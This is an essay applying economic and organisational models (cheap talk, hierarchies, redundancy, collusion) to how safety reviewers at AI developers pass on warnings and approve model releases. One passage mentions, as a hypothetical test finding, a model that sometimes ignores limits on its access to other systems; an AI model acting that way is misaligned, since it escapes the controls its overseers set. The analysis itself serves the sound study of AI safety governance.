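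Suppose a model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A reviewer knows the number, but the executive who chooses the safeguards doesn't. The executive wants their strictness to match the danger, so a danger of 0.4 calls for a strictness of 0.4. The reviewer is more cautious and wants, say, 0.05 more, or 0.45 in this case. Both people know the size of this difference, which is called the reviewer's bias. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the strictness the executive chooses and the strictness that person wants.

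Complete honesty can't last in this situation. If the executive believed every report, the reviewer would report 0.45 when the danger was 0.4. An executive who realized this would subtract 0.05, the reviewer would then add 0.10, and so on.

Vague reports can last. The reviewer indicates only whether the danger is in, say, the low, medium or high range, and the executive acts on the midpoint of that range. To exaggerate, the reviewer would have to report the next range up, which for most levels of danger would lead to stricter safeguards than even the reviewer wants.

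The boundaries between ranges limit how many the reviewer can use. A reviewer who sees a danger exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so the reviewer's ideal response must lie halfway between the executive's responses to them. *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024), shows that this makes each range wider than the one below it by four times the bias. All the ranges must fit between 0 and 1, so a reviewer with bias b can use N ranges only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Dean (2017) derives an equivalent condition in *Cheap Talk*.

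| Reviewer's bias | Most messages the executive can tell apart | Range of danger behind each message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.3; 0.3 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which carries no information | 0 to 1 |

Even a small bias makes a reviewer's reports much less informative, especially about dangerous models. With a bias of 0.05, a cautious reviewer reports every risk level from 0.47 upwards as "high". The executive can learn from this reviewer that a model is very safe, but not whether a worrying model is moderately dangerous or catastrophic.

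The ranges are reversed when the sender is less worried than the executive, as with a research team that wants to ship. Such a team gives vague reassurances but precise alarms. This fits the common-sense idea that people are most believable when they admit something against their own interest.

The reviewer doesn't benefit from any of this. Wolitzky notes that in this version of the model, both sides prefer the equilibrium in which more information gets through. (An equilibrium is a set of habits in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.) Another equilibrium always exists, in which the reviewer's messages mean nothing and the executive ignores them. A company could get stuck there even if its executives and reviewers wanted nearly the same thing.

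Much of what real reviewers send doesn't fit the model's assumption that a sender can send any message regardless of the truth. For example, a reviewer would have to forge the log of a successful attack that never happened. Bias matters more for judgements that no log can settle, such as whether the testers tried hard enough or whether six points is a comfortable margin. Attaching the evidence helps with both causes of loss, because it restores the doubts to the summary and gives the reviewer less room to slant it.

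### Adding a go-between

In a company with a review layer, the tester usually doesn't talk to the executive. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies a chain of people who each want to influence the final decision and can each change the message. It first considers pure-strategy equilibria, in which each person always treats the same message in the same way. In these equilibria, a go-between can't improve communication, and one with a larger bias can only reduce what gets through. The order of the people in the chain makes no difference, so putting the most trusted reviewer last doesn't help.

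For example, a tester with a bias of 0.1 can send two messages, and the executive responds to "low" with a strictness of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. If a reviewer between them hears "low", the reviewer expects a danger of 0.15 and wants a strictness of 0.15 plus the reviewer's own bias. As long as that bias is 0.25 or less, 0.15 is at least as close to what the reviewer wants as 0.65 is, so the reviewer passes the message on unchanged. A reviewer with a larger bias would change every "low" to "high", and the executive would learn nothing.

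This is very different from Williamson's steady shrinkage. Here the executive loses no information if the reviewer is moderately biased, but loses all of it if the bias is strong. The moderately biased reviewer reports honestly partly because someone who knows only that the danger is "low" can't exaggerate it by a small amount.

Ambrus and colleagues get the opposite result when people in the chain sometimes respond differently to the same message. A go-between can then improve communication, because a little unreliability can make people more willing to tell the truth. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) retell the economist Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in just one of two situations. If it arrives, the recipient knows which situation it is. If it doesn't, the recipient can't be sure and has to respond more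 moderately, which suits the sender in the other situation well enough to stay silent. With a perfectly reliable messenger, the two couldn't communicate at all. Blume and colleagues found that a small amount of noise can improve outcomes for almost every size of bias in the uniform example.

An executive who would ignore an anxious tester may take some notice of an alarm that a more relaxed reviewer has let through. The *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) gives formulas for working out an example. Suppose a tester has a bias of 0.3 towards caution, which is too large for the tester to convey anything to the executive directly, and a reviewer has a bias of 0.1 in the other direction. The tester reports "low" for dangers below 0.2 and "high" for the rest. The reviewer passes on every "low" but changes three out of every eight "high"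 reports to "low". The executive responds with a strictness of 0.4 to "low" and 0.6 to "high", instead of the 0.5 they would choose with no information. This reduces the executive's expected loss by 12%.

Real reviewers don't decide at random whether to pass on an alarm, but Ambrus and colleagues show that the same pattern appears if the others are slightly unsure of the reviewer's bias. Some reviewers would always suppress the alarm and others would always pass it on, which looks random from the outside.

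It would still be a poor design for safety review. The improvement is an average, and the suppressed alarms include some about the most dangerous AI models. In the model, a catastrophe is also just a large error on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas safety review is meant to avoid a few very bad outcomes.

A second mediator can sometimes lead the first to report more faithfully. *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022) assumes that everyone in the chain publicly commits to a reporting rule in advance. A single mediator never leaves the original sender better off than communicating directly. Adding a second can leave the sender better off than having only one, because the first may pass information on faithfully to avoid provoking more distortion by the second. A safety framework with preset thresholds somewhat resembles such a commitment, although reviewers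 have far more discretion than the mediators in this model.

### When one intermediary is best

In all of these chains, the go-between has only the information the sender provides. But a review group usually hears from several teams, which can change the answer. *Designing Communication Hierarchies* (Migrow, 2018) examines which reporting structure a manager should choose when several biased experts each hold a piece of the evidence.

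His simplest example has two experts, who could be testers at an AI developer. Each runs one test, which raises an alarm with a probability equal to the model's danger. Both testers want the manager to be stricter than the manager would like, and by the same amount, which is their bias. If they report to the manager separately, both will be honest only if their bias is at most 1/8, and even one will be honest only if it is at most 1/6.

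If one tester instead reports to the other, who tells the manager only whether both tests were clean or at least one raised an alarm, honest reporting holds up to a bias of 3/16. When the bias is above 1/8 but no more than 3/16, the manager does strictly better with the second tester as a go-between.

It works because a lie now moves the manager's choice further than the testers want. If they claim an alarm after two clean tests, the choice jumps from 0.25 to 0.625. When both testers report separately and the manager believes them, a false alarm moves the choice by only 0.25, so lying is more tempting.

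More generally, still assuming that all levels of danger are equally likely, Migrow finds that a single intermediary is best when the experts' biases are close to one another and far from the manager's, or when they are all close to the manager's. OpenAI's SAG could fit either description, depending on how much more cautious its members are than the chief executive. If the experts have very different biases, the manager in Migrow's model does better to split them into groups with similar biases.

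Under this arrangement, Migrow's manager never finds out whether one test or both raised an alarm. That may be tolerable if the company only has to choose between releasing a model and holding it back, but it is a serious gap if the company has to decide how much protection the model needs.

### Reluctance to pass on bad news

People hold back bad news even when they have no stake in the decision. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum" about undesirable messages. In their experiment, participants with a message for a stranger were more likely to say what it was about when the news was good.

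Later experiments repeated the finding and tried to explain it. In 1987 Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had people tell a stranger the result of a test. Participants hesitated longer before reporting a failure than a success, but only when the stranger could see them. This suggests that people hesitate at least partly to manage how they look to others, and not simply because bad news distresses them.

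Telling a chief executive that a model isn't ready has higher stakes than telling a stranger about a failed test, and a reviewer may fear for their job as well as feel awkward. But the company pays reviewers to find dangers, so bad news from them is less embarrassing. If Bond and Anderson were right about visibility, reviewers should be less reluctant to give bad news in written reports than in meetings. A company could also require every report to include a section on the strongest reason against release, so that nobody has to volunteer bad news.

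### What executives gain from reviewers

Without reviewers, an executive would receive thousands of pages of test results, most of them unintelligible to a non-specialist, and so would not get the full truth either. As Williamson pointed out, a fully occupied executive can take in something new only by giving up detail about something else. Migrow cites economic theory in which hierarchies exist largely to reduce the resources needed to process information.

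*Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* (Broniatowski, 2019) makes the most direct argument for translators. It argues that people decide mainly on the gist, a simple and meaningful category such as "safe" or "dangerous", and much less on the details. It recommends that intelligence agencies train professional communicators to get the gist from experts and explain it to decision-makers. If the communicator gives only details, the decision-maker will still form a gist, possibly the wrong one. For example, an executive who hears "44%" may think "less than half, so fine".

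Broniatowski wants communicators to explicitly link any details they give to the gist, so the advice isn't a recommendation to absorb uncertainty, though it can sound like one. For the hacking tests, the gist might be that the model is probably close to being dangerous and the team hasn't tested it hard enough to be sure. The report would then include the crashed runs to explain why the testing was insufficient.

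His advice for experts who disagree is to look for an overarching gist that integrates their views. This is riskier, because a committee in a hurry could easily settle on something bland that nobody objects to. Sometimes the most useful gist is that the testers disagree, and about what.

Reviewers can also check and combine evidence. A reviewer with access to the logs can catch the tester's mistakes and preserve the tester's doubts. A reviewer who hears from several teams can notice when two mildly worrying results are very worrying together. For example, one team might find that a model is fairly good at hacking, and another that it sometimes ignores limits on its access to other systems. Each team might think its own result isn't worth raising with the chief executive.

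All these benefits depend on what the reviewer can see. A reviewer who reads only the summary can translate it, but can't verify it and has little other information to combine it with. That reviewer adds a handover to Williamson's chain without removing any. The role is then close to that of the pure go-between in Ambrus and colleagues' model, who can at best do no harm in the simpler equilibria.

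### A second route to the top

A company can keep its reviewers and still give warnings another way up. The simplest argument for this is that the executive can compare the two versions. In another example from the appendix by Ambrus and colleagues, a tester with a bias of 0.1 faces two go-betweens, each with a bias of 0.8. Either go-between alone would turn every "low" message into "high". But if the tester reports to both, and each reports separately to the executive, the original message can get through intact. The executive treats conflicting reports as a sign that the danger is zero, which would lead to the result the go-betweens like least, so neither gains by lying unless the other tells the same lie.

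Relaxing whenever reports conflict would be an absurd safety rule. But the example also works in reverse. If the go-betweens are far too keen to ship, the executive should assume the worst when their reports conflict, which is a sensible precaution anyway. The two routes have to be independent, because go-betweens who answer to the same product chief can agree on a story beforehand.

The tester can do some of the checking too. Arieli and colleagues describe a result by Laclau and co-authors on networks in which information flows in both directions. If two separate paths connect the sender and recipient, the sender can find out whether someone garbled the message on one path and resend it by the other, which works as well as communicating directly. An AI developer could do something similar with little effort by showing testers the final recommendation before it goes to the executive. OpenAI's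 staff could already request a summary under the 2025 framework, but they had to know to ask.

More channels don't always provide more information. Punishing conflicting reports works when both people know the same thing, but Migrow points out that it fails when each expert has their own imperfect evidence, because honest experts will then sometimes contradict each other. One team may get 44% and another 53% because they prompted the model differently. If the executive treated every conflict as proof of bad faith, the teams would probably learn to settle their differences before anyone else heard about them.

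*Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) finds that, in its model of cheap talk, the receiver can't fully learn the truth no matter how many senders there are. In laboratory experiments with several senders, senders tended to exaggerate, receivers relied on rules of thumb, and usually only part of the information got through.

Consulting more people can even make an executive worse off. In *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, Thordal-Le Quement models a decision-maker who consults experts one at a time, at a cost each time, without knowing which are unbiased and which always want the highest possible action. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage further consultation, so each expert's advice is less useful when the decision-maker consults more widely. The decision-maker can end up worse off when more experts are available, when the experts are more trustworthy, or when consulting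 them costs less.

These models leave out some drawbacks of a second route around the reviewer. Executives have limited time, and a reviewer whom everyone bypasses may stop trying to resolve problems. A tester who goes over a manager's head may also be punished for it later. So the case for a second route is strongest when people use it for serious disagreements, when they send the evidence with the complaint, and when the complaint goes to someone other than the executive who wants to ship.

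It also helps if the route is automatic, because then nobody has to decide to go around anyone. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, internal feedback went to the board before a release.

Simulations based on Williamson's model give some support to parallel reporting lines (dual hierarchies). *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations*, which simulated organisations with 3 to 11 levels, concludes that dual hierarchies suit small organisations and those with high turnover, while mentoring works better in large, stable ones. These conclusions come from an equation, not from observing real companies. But safety teams at AI developers do tend to be small, and many of OpenAI's safety team leaders left in 2024.

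A second route doesn't help people who don't know what to report or whom to tell. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes an unnamed former OpenAI employee who wrote to a news site in April 2025 that details of the company's safety procedures had been "very siloed" even for people working there. The employee said they could never really tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

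This account comes from one anonymous person, who doesn't specify which procedures were involved or mention any warning that went missing. A company may also have good reasons to restrict the details of some tests, such as those on biological weapons. OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous". The company had recently put all its safety governance under the SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, while spreading the work of testing and safeguards across several teams.

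A single group in charge of governance, like Migrow's single intermediary, should make it easier for staff to know whom to tell. It does less to address the rest of the employee's complaint, because staff can't recognise a breach if they don't know what the company has promised. For example, a tester who has never heard of the 50% threshold has little reason to mention that 44% was probably too low.

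## Do more layers of approval catch more mistakes?

A second reviewer can cut the number of unsafe models a company releases by more than two-thirds or make no difference, depending in large part on how the two reviewers affect each other. This is true even if every warning reaches them undistorted, because people can misjudge a clear report.

### Two ways to be wrong

*The Architecture of Economic Systems*, by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986), examines how an organisation's structure affects its mistakes, given that people sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. It compares hierarchies, in which every level must approve a project, with polyarchies, in which any one approval is enough. At an AI developer, the two mistakes are approving an unsafe model and blocking a safe one.

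Suppose a reviewer approves 30% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must approve, 9% of unsafe models (0.3 × 0.3) and 81% of safe ones get through. If either can approve alone, the figures are 51% and 99%.

| Rule | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 90% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve (hierarchy) | 9% | 81% |
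| Two reviewers, either can approve (polyarchy) | 51% | 99% |
| Three reviewers, two must approve (committee) | 22% | 97% |

With two reviewers, a company can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. A committee of three that decides by majority makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer, but it needs three independent reviews and still approves more than twice as many unsafe models as the hierarchy. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) later worked out the best size for each structure and the best level of consensus for a committee, weighing the two kinds of mistake against the cost of further evaluation.

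In these terms, OpenAI's process has only one layer of approval, the chief executive or a delegate. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) below only advises, and the board above can only reverse the decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy was closer to a hierarchy with two layers, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together.

A company can also create a polyarchy by accident. If a team can take a rejected model to another committee, only one committee has to approve it. Resubmitting has a similar effect. A team that kept sending the same unsafe model to our two reviewers would have a 25% chance of getting it through within three attempts, if they judged it afresh each time. The industry as a whole is a sort of polyarchy too, because a dangerous capability becomes available as soon as one developer releases it. If five developers each had an unsafe model and two independent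 reviewers like ours, there would be a 38% chance of at least one model getting through.

### Reviewers who rely on the same tests

The 9% depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict in 80% of cases, because both rely on the same tests, and judges independently in the other 20%. Then 25.8% of unsafe models get through, along with 88.2% of safe ones. The second reviewer now blocks only a fifth as many additional unsafe models as an independent reviewer would, and a fifth as many additional safe ones, while probably taking just as long. An executive who thinks the two are independent will also underestimate the share of unsafe models that get through by almost a factor of three.

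Adding more reviewers may not help if they all rely on the same test results. Suppose the tests miss the danger in a quarter of unsafe models, perhaps because testers didn't try hard enough to draw out the models' abilities. If reviewers have nothing else to go on, at least a quarter of unsafe models will get through, however many reviewers there are. Sah (1991) discusses a theorem that a system built from enough unreliable parts can be completely reliable, and objects that this requires infinitely many parts and so an infinite cost. Even infinitely many reviewers would not catch dangers that the tests failed to reveal.

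The 80% figure is hypothetical, but the true figure could be high at OpenAI, where the SAG and the chief executive rely on the same tests unless the SAG asks for a "deep dive".

An extra layer of protection can add a danger as well as a backup. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, made this point about the guards at American nuclear sites, whose numbers officials rushed to increase after the attacks of September 11. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, retells Sagan's example of an aircraft. A spare engine helps if another one stops, but any engine can also catch fire and bring down the plane. Engineers call a fault that disables every component at once a common-mode error. An extra guard adds a similar danger because he or she might be working for the terrorists. An AI developer also takes this kind of risk when it gives more reviewers access to a model or to the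 details of biological tests, since any of them could leak what they see.

The evidence for common-mode errors in human checks comes mostly from individual cases. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a bank in Northern Ireland whose vault could be opened only by two managers working together. In 2004 thieves kidnapped both managers' families and stole £26 million. One of the managers was charged with taking part but was acquitted. In 1984 officials added guards at the home of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, after death threats. Two guards later assassinated her, including one of those who had been added.

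Such cases show that a shared cause can defeat a double check, but not how often this happens. Ghaffarzadegan used a computer simulation to investigate further. In the simulation, as managers hired more guards, security improved for a while and then fell before reaching the level they wanted, so they hired even more. Security fell partly because the simulation assumes that the ability to supervise guards stays fixed while their number grows. A company that supervised its new guards properly might avoid this decline.

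### Reviewers who rely on each other

Reviewers may also become less careful because they know someone else is checking. If each approves 55% of unsafe models instead of 30%, about 30% get past both (0.55 × 0.55), the same share one careful reviewer would approve. If they also become more lenient with safe models and approve 95% of those, about 90% get past both. The pair then performs about as well as one careful reviewer but costs twice as much.

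Sagan called this social shirking. Ghaffarzadegan notes that it is close to the bystander effect, which psychologists have studied since the 1960s, in which people are less likely to act when they expect others to. People in an ambiguous situation also look at how others react, so a group can stay calm because everyone sees that the others are calm. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, describes two pilots who were supposed to identify some helicopters independently. The second couldn't get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

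There is decent evidence that shirking happens, but much less on how strong it is among professionals whose job is to look for problems. Bunn (2004) made this criticism of Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reaches zero with six guards. Bunn pointed out that no public data supported these figures, and that the collapse disappears if each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. If the reduction is 5%, total effectiveness rises almost to 100% and stays there to the end of Bunn's graph.

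We can apply the same assumptions to our reviewers, each of whom catches 70% of unsafe models when working alone. The table gives the share of unsafe models that would still get through.

| Effect of each added reviewer on everyone's catch rate | 1 reviewer | 2 reviewers | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 9% | 3% | under 1% |
| Falls by 5% of its current level | 30% | 11% | 5% | 1% |
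| Falls by 15% of its current level | 30% | 16% | 12% | 10% |
| Falls by 15 percentage points | 30% | 20% | 22% | 59% |

A second reviewer helps under all of these assumptions. The benefit disappears only if the reviewers become so much less careful that each misses 55% of unsafe models instead of 30%. That could happen in a company where review has become a formality, but I would be surprised if it were typical. The assumptions matter far more for a company considering a fourth or fifth layer.

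Bunn thought the percentage version more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, and the sites' managers evidently don't think the guards stop working. This is weak evidence because, as Sagan noted, officials also add guards to be seen doing something. Bunn's point that numbers can make people more effective is stronger. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might stay and fight. Similarly, three reviewers may resist pressure from an impatient chief executive when a lone reviewer would give in.

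The field evidence Bunn cites concerns more ordinary problems. After September 11, regulators ordered tighter security. Interviews and other sources suggested that some plants then overworked their guards, hired and trained them less carefully, and held down their pay. An AI developer that sets up a new committee in a hurry could have the same problems, especially if it asks the same few experts to do the extra reviews.

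### Builders who feel protected

Sagan's third mechanism is overcompensation, in which the people being protected take more risks. Researchers who believe that two reviewers will catch any serious problem may train a riskier model or do less testing of their own.

Suppose 5 of every 100 models that reach review are unsafe, and a single reviewer would approve 1.5 of those 5 on average. With two independent reviewers, builders would have to submit almost 17 unsafe models per 100 before 1.5 got through. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict in 80% of cases, about 6 would be enough. The less independent the second reviewer is, the less extra risk-taking by builders it takes to cancel the benefit of the second check.

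Ghaffarzadegan's simulation gave a similar result. Overcompensation alone didn't reduce security, but it left the system vulnerable to common-mode errors. This mechanism has the least direct evidence of the three here, and a simulation can't show whether AI researchers behave this way.

### Who really decides

People may sign off on an AI model without judging it, a possibility we have ignored so far. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's economic model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior tries to learn enough to assess it. If she succeeds, she picks the project she prefers; otherwise she accepts the proposal, because she might choose something worse on her own.

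If the superior becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate has real authority with probability

(1 − E) × e

If a chief executive has time to understand only one release in five, and the SAG always understands the evidence, the SAG effectively decides the other 80%, although it has no veto. Its power grows as the executive's workload increases. Aghion and Tirole conclude that it is always best for a firm to overload its superiors to some extent, because subordinates investigate more when they expect less interference.

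The same reasoning implies that some vetoes are nearly useless. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept what they are given if they get involved only once the documents arrive. A board committee that first hears about a model a few days before release is in a similar position. If it signs whatever the first reviewer approved, 30% of unsafe models still get through.

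The basic model is hard to apply to safety because it assumes that even a proposal that mainly suits the subordinate leaves the superior no worse off than doing nothing, which is why she signs without checking. An unsafe AI model could leave everyone much worse off. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one project would do harm. An uninformed superior can then refuse to sign until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful project, provided she can verify the evidence. Similarly, a director who can't design a biosecurity test can still ask to see the results of one, though this won't help with judgements that records can't settle.

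In the model, each side also investigates less when it expects the other to investigate more, because its own work is then less likely to affect the outcome. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what misconduct looks like and closer checks do improve behaviour. Safety review includes both kinds of work. Double-checking is probably safer for questions such as whether the team ran every required test than for an open-ended search for new dangers, where the first reviewer may stop looking.

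Having several superiors can make checking better or worse. Each may leave the checking to the others, or several people who each check a little may cover more than one busy person could. If their aims differ, a veto is more likely, and each has more reason to look at the evidence personally. But the subordinate may be able to play them off against each other.

Outsiders can't tell from an organisation chart who has real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, and correcting for proposals that nobody made because they expected a refusal. They also suggest finding out whom people try to win over. If product managers spend the week before a launch lobbying the chair of an advisory group, the group probably has real authority.

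### The cost of delay and of blocking safe models

If 5 of every 100 models are unsafe, a single reviewer would block 9.5 of the 95 safe ones and approve 1.5 of the unsafe ones. If a second, independent reviewer also had to approve each release, the company would block 18 safe models and release 0.45 unsafe ones. It would block about eight more safe models for each extra unsafe one it stopped. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the second reviewer is worth adding if releasing an unsafe model is more than eight times as bad as blocking a safe one.

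The required ratio triples with each further reviewer, to 24 for the third and 73 for the fourth. It also rises when unsafe models are rarer. If one model in 200 were unsafe, the second reviewer would block 85 safe models for each unsafe one stopped. These ratios might be acceptable for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, but they are hard to justify when the worst plausible failure is minor. It therefore makes sense for a company to add reviewers only where the possible harm is severe.

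A company usually releases a blocked model later, after more tests or with stronger safeguards, so the main downside of blocking it is delay. The company loses revenue and may fall behind a competitor, and customers wait for something useful. Delay can also reduce safety if the new model has better safeguards than the one already on sale.

False alarms may also make the reviewers less effective. With the two independent reviewers, four out of five blocked models would be safe. An executive who noticed this might start overruling objections out of habit, including correct ones.

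Time pressure has the same effect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior spends less time investigating a product that will soon be obsolete, and is more likely to approve it without having learned anything. A developer that expects to replace an AI model within months has a similar incentive to investigate less. A subordinate whose proposal the superior would dislike may also submit it late to leave less time for scrutiny, although a shrewd superior would treat the lateness as a reason to look harder.

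Reviewers can work in parallel to save time. If two reviewers each need two weeks, the company waits two weeks instead of four. This takes more hours of work in total because the second reviewer can't build on the first one's work, but it also prevents the second reviewer from copying the first one's verdict.

### When a second reviewer is worth having

A company that already has one competent reviewer should probably spend money on gathering separate evidence before adding another approver. If the second reviewer repeated the first one's verdict in 40% of cases instead of 80%, the share of unsafe models getting through would fall from 25.8% to 17.4%. To rely less on the first verdict, the second reviewer would need access to the model or the original logs, and enough time to run some new tests.

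The teams should also use different methods, because two teams that run their own tests with the same prompting technique can miss the same ability. One might use automated hacking challenges while the other asks human experts to attempt an attack with the model's help. This is expensive, and the teams will sometimes disagree even when neither has made a mistake, but the company can at least use a disagreement to decide what to investigate.

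A named person also has to be responsible for the release decision, because someone who must answer for it has less room to assume that others have checked it. Each reviewer can likewise sign for a specific question, such as whether the testers drew out the model's full abilities. But if every question has a different reviewer, each is checked only once, and dividing the work adds no redundancy. A sensible compromise is to have two people examine the few questions where a mistake would be worst, with each writing down a verdict before seeing the other's.

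A developer could test whether its own layers work. Bunn proposed measuring how guards' performance changes with their number during the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. An AI developer could similarly give two reviewers some reports on models with a known dangerous ability that the tests had understated, then count how many each reviewer caught alone and how many both missed. Bunn warned that guards know when an exercise is under way, which probably hides any shirking, and he wanted people independent of the guard force to design the exercises. Reviewers likewise should not be able to tell which reports were planted.

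## What reasons does a reviewer have to object or stay silent?

A reviewer who has found a danger still has to decide whether to report it. An objection may delay a product, annoy the colleagues who built it and put the reviewer's job at risk, while most of its benefit goes to people outside the company who will never hear about it. So whether reviewers speak up depends partly on who pays them, who can dismiss them, and what the people they review can offer them.

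### Tirole's model of collusion

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; journal version 1986) models an organisation as a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The principal wants to know something about the agent, such as how productive the agent is. The supervisor sometimes finds proof and sometimes finds nothing. The supervisor can hide proof but can't forge it, so an empty report may mean that the supervisor found nothing or is covering for the agent.

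If the proof would hurt the agent, the agent can offer the supervisor a share of what silence is worth. Suppose the agent gains G from silence and the principal pays the supervisor R for the proof. The agent can offer anything up to G, so the principal can count on seeing the proof only if

R ≥ G

At an AI developer, the agent could be the team that built a model, and the proof could be the log of a successful attack carried out with the model's help. If a delay would cost the team $500,000 in bonuses, the company would have to pay the reviewer at least that much to turn in the log. In practice, a team can't easily hand over cash, but it can support the reviewer's promotion, help with the reviewer's research, or be pleasant to work with. If the reviewer values these favours at a fifth of what the team stands to lose, the company would only need to pay $100,000.

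Supervisors and subordinates can start trading favours without planning to. Tirole took examples from the sociologists Michel Crozier and Melville Dalton, who had described such exchanges in workplaces. He concluded that these coalitions can considerably reduce both supervisors' effort and communication within a hierarchy.

A company can respond by paying more for proof or by giving the team less to gain from silence, for example by not linking bonuses to launch dates. The second is probably better for safety review. Rewarding proof works for attack logs, but where review depends on judgement, rewarding alarms would just produce more of them. Tirole argued that a supervisor is of no use if the principal can't verify anything the supervisor reports.

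The model also assumes that the principal wants the truth. A chief executive who would rather not have the log on file is more like the agent, and the principal is then the board or the public. Such a chief executive doesn't need to offer the reviewer favours, because he or she already controls the reviewer's pay and job. At OpenAI, for instance, the leadership decides every year whether to reappoint members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

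### Not looking, and surprise checks

A reviewer can also avoid finding proof in the first place. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended Tirole's model to cases where the agent pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor. The principal can prevent this by increasing the difference between the supervisor's pay for a report with evidence and for one without. If monitoring takes little effort and is likely to turn something up, the principal can ignore the problem.

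Safety review is vulnerable to reviewers who choose not to look, because searching for a rare and well-hidden ability in an AI model takes a lot of effort and is unlikely to succeed. A SAG member could look away without making a deal with anyone, simply by never asking for a "deep dive", and nobody could later show that the member had hidden anything.

Someone can check the reviewers' work, and these checks work better when reviewers can't predict them. Calvo and Wellisz's argument that firms can keep adding levels relied on unpredictable checks. Suppose a head of safety re-examines one report in ten, and a reviewer can save a day's work, worth $1,000, by skimming a report. If reviewers know which reports the head will re-examine, they will be careful with those and skim the other 90%. If they don't know, skimming any report carries a 10% chance of being caught, so they will do all of them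 properly as long as getting caught would cost them more than $10,000.

The head of safety does the same amount of checking in both cases. Surprise checks also work at every level, because supervisors who may be checked themselves have a reason to supervise properly.

Surprise checks only help if the checker can tell careful work from careless work. Reviewers who all missed a danger because they relied on the same weak test would pass the check. The checker also has to want careful work, which is doubtful if the checker is an executive with a launch date to meet. Reviewers can also run surprise checks on the teams they review, by picking test runs at random and reading the logs instead of accepting the examples the team selected.

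### What an objection can cost

Employees of AI developers often receive part of their pay in shares that they keep only if they stay for a set time. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that most OpenAI staff work "at-will", so the company can usually dismiss them without giving a reason, and that they could lose lucrative payouts if dismissed.

The figures in the following calculation are hypothetical. A reviewer holds $3 million in unvested shares. The reviewer has a 5% chance of losing the job before the shares vest, which rises to 10% if they object to a release. The objection has a 30% chance of delaying the release, and a delay would lower the share price by 1%. Without a delay, there is a 2% chance of an accident that would halve the share price.

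| Effect of objecting | Calculation | Change in the reviewer's expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Greater risk of losing the shares | 5% × $3 million | −$150,000 |
| A delay lowers the share price | 30% × 1% × $3 million | −$9,000 |
| A delay prevents the accident | 30% × 2% × 50% × $3 million | +$9,000 |

The risk of losing the job matters far more here than the share price, even if objecting raises the chance of dismissal by only half a percentage point, an expected loss of $15,000 for the reviewer. On these numbers, the company's ability to take the shares away is a bigger problem than the common worry that reviewers who own shares will want the company to ship.

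A company could remove most of this cost by letting reviewers keep their shares if it dismisses them, except in cases of serious misconduct. But any dispute would then be about what counts as misconduct. Paying reviewers in cash instead would also work, although they would still have a salary to lose, and good researchers might prefer an employer that offers shares.

The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, so an accident that killed a thousand people would count only as a fall in the share price. It also leaves out conscience. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company. But if the people most willing to make such sacrifices leave, the remaining reviewers may be less inclined to object.

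Staying silent can also hurt a reviewer's career, because someone who approved a model that later caused a disaster would have a hard time finding another job in safety. But colleagues notice an objection immediately, while a missed danger may not come to light for years, if ever.

### What technology workers told researchers

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people whose work was to bring ethics into AI product development. They found that companies' policies often had little connection with what product teams did. Ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and couldn't easily express their work in the metrics managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from the people and knowledge they depended on. As a result, individuals took a large personal risk when they raised a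 problem, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

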